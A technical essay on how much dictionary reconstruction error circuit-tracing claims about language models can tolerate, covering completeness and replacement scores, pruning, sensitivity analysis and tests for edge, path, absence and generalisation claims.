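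Feature completeness is too strong to be a useful assumption for circuit graphs, because every practical dictionary leaves an error and some of that error affects the output. A claim about the effect of f on g can rely on the narrower assumption that no later reconstruction error both responds to f and affects g. Researchers can test whether later errors respond to f by ablating f and measuring how those errors change. In the extended example, ablating f would reduce the missed amount n from 0.8 to 0, so the assumption would hold only if n had no effect on g.

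## How much reconstruction error can a circuit claim tolerate?

A reconstruction error that would overturn one claim about a circuit may be irrelevant to another. Take the chain from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". A researcher might make any of four claims about it:

- **Direct edge:** on this prompt, the "Texas" features directly raised the input of the "say Austin" features.
- **Full path:** named features connect the words of the prompt to the answer without a gap.
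- **Absence:** the model used no other mechanism, such as a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.
- **New inputs:** the model will answer similar questions about other cities in the same way.

A direct edge can be correct even if most of the target's input comes from an error node. But if someone claims that a memorised link is absent, even a small error can make that claim false, because the error may contain the link.

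### Why unexplained variance is a poor guide

Suppose an activation has length 10 after subtracting the average, and the dictionary leaves 10% of its squared length unexplained. The error e then has squared length 10, so its length is √10, or about 3.16. If a later feature's encoder direction w has length 1, the error adds w · e to that feature's input, which is about 3.16 times the cosine of the angle between w and e.

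The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. If the error pointed in a random direction, its typical contribution to the later feature would be 3.16/√2304, or about 0.07. If it lined up exactly with w, its contribution would be 3.16. A captured feature with an activity of 1 and a decoder direction parallel to w would contribute 1. The same 10% of unexplained variance could therefore be negligible or outweigh the named features.

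The general limit is |w · e| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖e‖, where the double bars mean length. For this limit alone to guarantee that the error contributes less than 0.1 in the example, the error's length would have to be below 0.1, which is an FVU below 0.01%. Practical dictionaries have an FVU about a thousand times higher. The largest transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues have normalised errors of 11.5% and 21.7%. If these are ratios of squared lengths, as FVU is, the error vectors are typically 34% and 47% as long as the true vectors.

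The figure for a random direction is probably too optimistic. Errors contain directions that the model uses, and training pushes later layers to respond to them. A researcher who looks at many later features will also find some larger contributions by chance. Among 10,000 features with unrelated encoder directions, the largest contribution from a random error would be about 0.25.

A researcher who has saved e does not need the limit, because the error edge w · e gives the error's exact contribution on each prompt. Readers of a paper that reports only FVU have only the limit, which is too loose to rule out much.

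### Direct edges and thresholds

The formula for a feature edge does not contain e, so even a large error leaves the edge correct for the dictionary's feature, though the feature's label may still be wrong. Researchers often want to say something stronger, namely that the earlier feature explains why the later one was active. The error then matters if it helps the later feature to cross its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and f is the only named source of input:

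| Prompt | Input from f | Input from errors | Total | Active without the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | Yes |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | No |

The errors contribute the same amount on both prompts. On prompt A, f alone is enough to activate the later feature. On prompt B, activation requires both f and the errors, so a diagram showing only f would explain it incompletely. The amount of error a circuit claim can tolerate therefore depends on how far the later feature's input exceeds its activation threshold.

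### Completeness and replacement scores

For whole graphs, Ameisen and colleagues calculate two scores from the same measure of influence that they compared with their ablation results. If A is the table of absolute edge values, scaled so that the edges into each node sum to 1, the influence matrix is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The power Aᵏ adds up all paths with k edges, so B contains the influence of each node on each other node by every route. The row for the output gives each node's influence on the answer. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, the calculation averages their rows, weighted by probability.

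*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the completeness score as the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and token embeddings rather than errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. It defines the replacement score as the share of end-to-end influence that travels from the embeddings to the output entirely through features. Embeddings and errors are the only nodes without inputs, so every path traced back from the output ends at one or the other. The replacement score therefore equals the total influence of the embeddings, and the errors account for the rest.

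The worked example shows how the scores differ. Treat u as an input token and g as the output, and take a prompt on which u = 1 and p = q = 0. Then f = 1, m = 1 and g = 1.5. The edge from f to g is 0.5 and the edge from the error is 1, which become 1/3 and 2/3 after division by their total. All of f's input comes from u. The scores are

replacement = 1/3 × 1 = 1/3

completeness = (1 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1) / (1 + 1/3) = 1/2.

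In the completeness formula, g has weight 1 and gets a third of its input from a named source, while f has weight 1/3 and gets all of its input from a named source. Explaining f raises the completeness score, although most of the influence on g still has no known origin. With the same network and dictionary, the replacement score would be 1/2 on the earlier prompt, where p was 1.

A higher replacement score does not imply more accurate edges. If the decoder includes part of the missing direction, writing f along d₁ + 0.5d₂, the edge from f to g doubles to 1 and the error edge falls to 0.5. The score rises from 1/3 to 2/3, but the edge from f to g now overstates the effect of the amount along d₁.

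Because the scores use absolute values, they can also understate an error's importance when other inputs cancel. If a node receives +10 and −9 from two features and +1 from an error, the error makes up 5% of the total absolute influence on the node but half of its net input of 2.

### How gaps compound along a path

Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for graphs of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Both dictionaries have 10 million features.

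| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

This result comes from a single prompt, but the cross-layer design also scored better on average over a larger set of prompts. Switching to it improved the scores more than any other change to the method, and adding features gave large but diminishing gains.

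The two dictionaries explain almost the same share of each node's input but differ greatly in how much influence they trace back to the prompt, probably because the unexplained shares compound along a path. If every node gets a share c of its input from named sources, a share cᵏ of the influence can be traced back k edges without a break. With c = 0.8, this is 64% for two edges, 41% for four and 17% for eight.

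On another prompt, the average path from the embeddings to the output had 2.3 edges in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Raising each graph's completeness score to the power of its path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. The calculation mixes two prompts and treats all nodes alike, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that path length accounts for most of the difference in replacement scores. Part of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage may therefore come from describing the computation in fewer steps, which need not be the steps the network takes.

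By the same formula, claims about full paths are demanding. For 90% of the influence to follow unbroken paths, each node would need to get about 95% of its input from named sources if the paths had two edges, and about 99% if they had eight.

Errors also compound when the replacement model runs without error terms, which helps explain why the transcoder with 11.5% error matched the original model's most likely next token on only 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues call this evaluation "hard" because one error anywhere in the computation can ruin the result. The test is useful for someone who wants to replace the model with the dictionary, but too strict for verifying a single edge.

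### Pruning omits further variables

Researchers remove most of a graph's nodes before reading it. Like reconstruction error, the removed features still affect the remaining nodes, but readers cannot see them. Dunefsky and colleagues suggested that error nodes could account for omitted computational paths as well as transcoder error. Ameisen and colleagues likewise count removed nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph.

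The results are for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym for the "International Advanced Security Group". The threshold is roughly the share of influence on the output that comes from the kept nodes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, 30% of the weighted input comes from outside the visible graph. Keeping 236 nodes reduces this to 13%, so on this prompt, more than half of the missing input comes from named features that the researchers pruned, rather than from what the dictionary fails to capture.

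Other studies make similar choices. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces edges for at most 7,500 features per graph, on the grounds that the others are unlikely to matter. That is reasonable for any single feature, but a hundred features that each have 0.2% of the influence would together have 20%.

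Pruning can also remove a common cause. Suppose a feature supplies 10% of the input to each of two later features, which each have an influence of 0.1 on the output. The first feature's influence is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the algorithm may well delete it while keeping the other two. The pruned graph would then violate causal sufficiency even if the dictionary had no reconstruction error. This violation is easier to repair than one caused by reconstruction error, because the researcher can put the feature back and read its label.

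The diagrams in published papers usually contain even fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score their diagrams, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that recognises a maths problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes versions of the two scores that count only the features a researcher has placed in a labelled group. These versions come from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. They suit a claim based on a diagram, because readers of the diagram see only the labelled groups.

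### When the two scores disagree

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) changed single facts in Gemma 2 2B and measured how well an existing cross-layer transcoder still described the model. They used MEMIT, an editing method that slightly changes the weights of several layers. One edit made the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They did not retrain the transcoder on the edited models.

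Over 20 trials, the replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about similar facts that the edit did not target. Friedman and Song conclude that the error nodes absorbed what the transcoder could no longer model. Training the transcoder further on the edited model, using general text, did not restore the replacement score.

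A simple chain shows how such a disagreement can arise. Suppose influence passes through a chain of five nodes whose input all comes from named sources, so both scores are 1. If 30% of one node's input then comes from an error instead, the replacement score falls to 0.7, because every path passes through that node. Completeness falls only to (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.7)/5 = 0.94. The real graphs are more complicated, but a localised change to the model's weights could plausibly have this effect.

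Completeness is the wrong score to rely on for claims about a full path, because it can stay high even when the graph is missing the one step the claim depends on.

Newer results show that neither score follows directly from FVU. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, although its transcoders explain only 70–80% of the variance. By comparison, the 18-layer model's transcoder had a smaller normalised error but lower scores on the "telephone" prompt. High scores are evidently compatible with a large reconstruction error, but this comparison can't show which transcoder is better because the models and prompts differ.

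The scores also vary with the length of the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tested 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and found that both scores rose with length, though the reason is unclear. A score from long conversations should not be used as a benchmark for short prompts.

### Sensitivity analysis

Some circuit graphs take their edges from regressions across prompts, as Causal Concept Graphs do. For these edges, sensitivity analysis is a more developed method for calculating how strong an omitted variable would have to be to change the conclusion. Researchers still have to argue about whether a variable that strong is plausible.

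*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) illustrates omitted-variable bias with a survey of refugees from Darfur. People who had been injured in attacks scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1. A critic might object that people in village centres were both more likely to be injured and more inclined towards peace. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the index by about 0.4 to explain the whole difference. Someone who knows the villages can judge whether an effect that large is believable.

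They express the strength of an omitted variable U through two shares of variance. For a cause X and an outcome Y, let R²(X) be the share of X's variance that U explains, and let R²(Y) be the share that U explains of whatever X leaves unexplained in Y. The bias in the slope then has the size

√[R²(Y) × R²(X) / (1 − R²(X))] × (standard deviation of Y left over after X) / (standard deviation of X).

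The robustness value is the size that both shares would need to have to reduce the slope to zero. If X explains a share R² of the variance in Y, and F = R²/(1 − R²), then

robustness value = ½ [√(F² + 4F) − F].

In the worked example, f has a variance of 2, g has a variance of 3.5, and the regression slope of g on f is 1. The feature therefore explains 2/3.5 = 4/7 of the variance in g, so F = 4/3 and the robustness value is 2/3. An omitted variable would have to explain two thirds of the variance in f and two thirds of the variance in g that f leaves unexplained to eliminate the slope. Half of the slope is spurious despite this high robustness value, since the true effect is 0.5.

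The missed amount m explains only 25% of the variance in f, but all of the variance in g that f leaves unexplained. Substituting these shares gives a bias of √(1 × 0.25/0.75) × √(1.5/2) = 0.5. The robustness value means only that the slope will not fall to zero if both shares are below 2/3, and the second share here is 1. The robustness value for halving the slope, about 0.43, would not have revealed the problem either, because it also assumes that both shares are equal.

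This imbalance is likely to be common in neural networks because they have no noise. In a social survey, much of the unexplained variation in the outcome is noise unrelated to the treatment. In a network with fixed attention patterns and normalisation denominators, any part of a later feature's input that doesn't come from the named features comes from the errors. If we regress that input on all the named features that feed it, the errors therefore account for all the variation left unexplained.

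The more suitable statistic is one Cinelli and Hazlett recommend for the extreme scenario where the omitted variable explains everything left over in the outcome. The omitted variable would have to explain at least as much of X as X explains of Y (4/7 in the example) to eliminate the slope. It would have to explain 25% of f to halve the slope, which is exactly the share that m explains.

This approach also works when the error contains many directions. In *sensemakr*, a tutorial for their software, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett explain that several omitted variables, even with nonlinear effects, cannot cause more bias than a single one with the same total explanatory power. A researcher can therefore treat the whole reconstruction error as one omitted variable. The software can also bound the bias by comparing the omitted variable with measured ones, for instance by assuming that it is at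 most twice as strongly related to X as one of them. In a circuit study, known features could serve as the measured variables. Cinelli and colleagues warn that simply copying a measured variable's shares of explained variance to the omitted one can seriously underestimate the bias.

There appear to be no published robustness values or similar bounds for a circuit graph. The closest work is the decomposition by Guo and colleagues, which uses gradients to calculate the omitted-variable part of a regression's error exactly. Researchers with access to the network can do better than a bound by using this calculation or adding the recorded error to the regression. Sensitivity analysis is more useful to readers of a published regression that does not report the errors, because they can calculate F by dividing the square of the slope's t-value by the degrees of freedom.

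### Claims that a mechanism is absent

The absence of a mechanism is hard to show with a graph because any error node might contain it. According to *circuit-tracer*, graphs may miss important mechanisms when a large share of the flow starts at error nodes. On the "telephone" prompt, the replacement score is 0.61, so 39% of the influence starts at error nodes, whose vectors can't be interpreted. Even if the score were 0.95, the error nodes could still contain a mechanism that determines which of two almost equally likely answers the model gives.

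Interventions allow a more modest claim, an upper limit on the net effect of other mechanisms for a given prompt. Suppose a researcher suppresses every named feature on the route through "Texas", and the model's preference for "Austin" over other cities falls by 80%. Other mechanisms then account for at most about 20% of the preference, in net terms. The true figure may be lower, because part of the "Texas" signal may remain in the reconstruction error and other components may compensate for the suppression. Two unknown mechanisms with opposite effects could also cancel, so a small net effect does not show that no other mechanisms exist.

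Researchers could also check whether their method would have found the mechanism if it had been there. They could do this with fact editing, which puts a known association into the model. If the association appears in the edited model's graph only as larger error nodes, the absence of a similar mechanism from an ordinary graph is weak evidence that the model lacks it. This would be a hard test for a dictionary trained before the edit, so a failure would be less informative than a success.

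### Claims about new inputs

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that the error terms in an attribution graph are specific to one prompt. To predict the model's behaviour on a new prompt from named features, a researcher has to replace the errors with a guess, such as their average over similar prompts.

The error such a prediction can tolerate depends on how much the error edges vary around that average. Suppose a later feature has a threshold of 2, and its predicted input, based on the named features, is 3 if a prompt mentions a state and 1 if it does not. If the error edges stay within 0.8 of their average on new prompts, every prediction about whether the feature is active will be right, but if they vary by 1.5, some will be wrong. A large error that hardly changes from prompt to prompt does not make these predictions wrong, because the average already includes it.

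### A test for each kind of claim

There is no published standard for how much reconstruction error each kind of claim can tolerate. The tests in this table are inferences from the results and calculations above and still need to be tested on real circuits.

| Claim | What to measure | When the claim stands |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edge | The feature edge, the total of the error edges into the same target, and the target's threshold | The edge is reliable for the dictionary's feature whatever the error. To say that named features were enough to activate the target, their input alone must exceed the threshold. |
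| Full path | The replacement score of the diagram as drawn, with pruned features counted as errors, and the effect of changing the first node in the original network | The score is at least as large as the share of influence claimed for the path, and the measured effect agrees with the one the path predicts. |
| Absence | The effect that remains after suppressing all the named routes, and whether the method detects a similar mechanism that researchers have added | The claim gives an upper limit for a stated set of prompts, and the method finds the added mechanism. |
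| New inputs | Error edges on new prompts, chosen before looking at the results | The error edges vary by less than the margin on which the prediction depends. |

In the worked example, with u = 1 and p = q = 0, these tests give different results for the same graph. The claim that f contributed 0.5 to g is correct. The claim that u acts on g mainly through f fails, because the replacement score is 1/3. The claim that u has no other route to g also fails, because g still rises by 1 if a researcher raises u by 1 in the network and holds f fixed. Predicting g from f on new prompts would work poorly, since the error edge has a variance of 2 across prompts and f's contribution has a variance of only 0.5.
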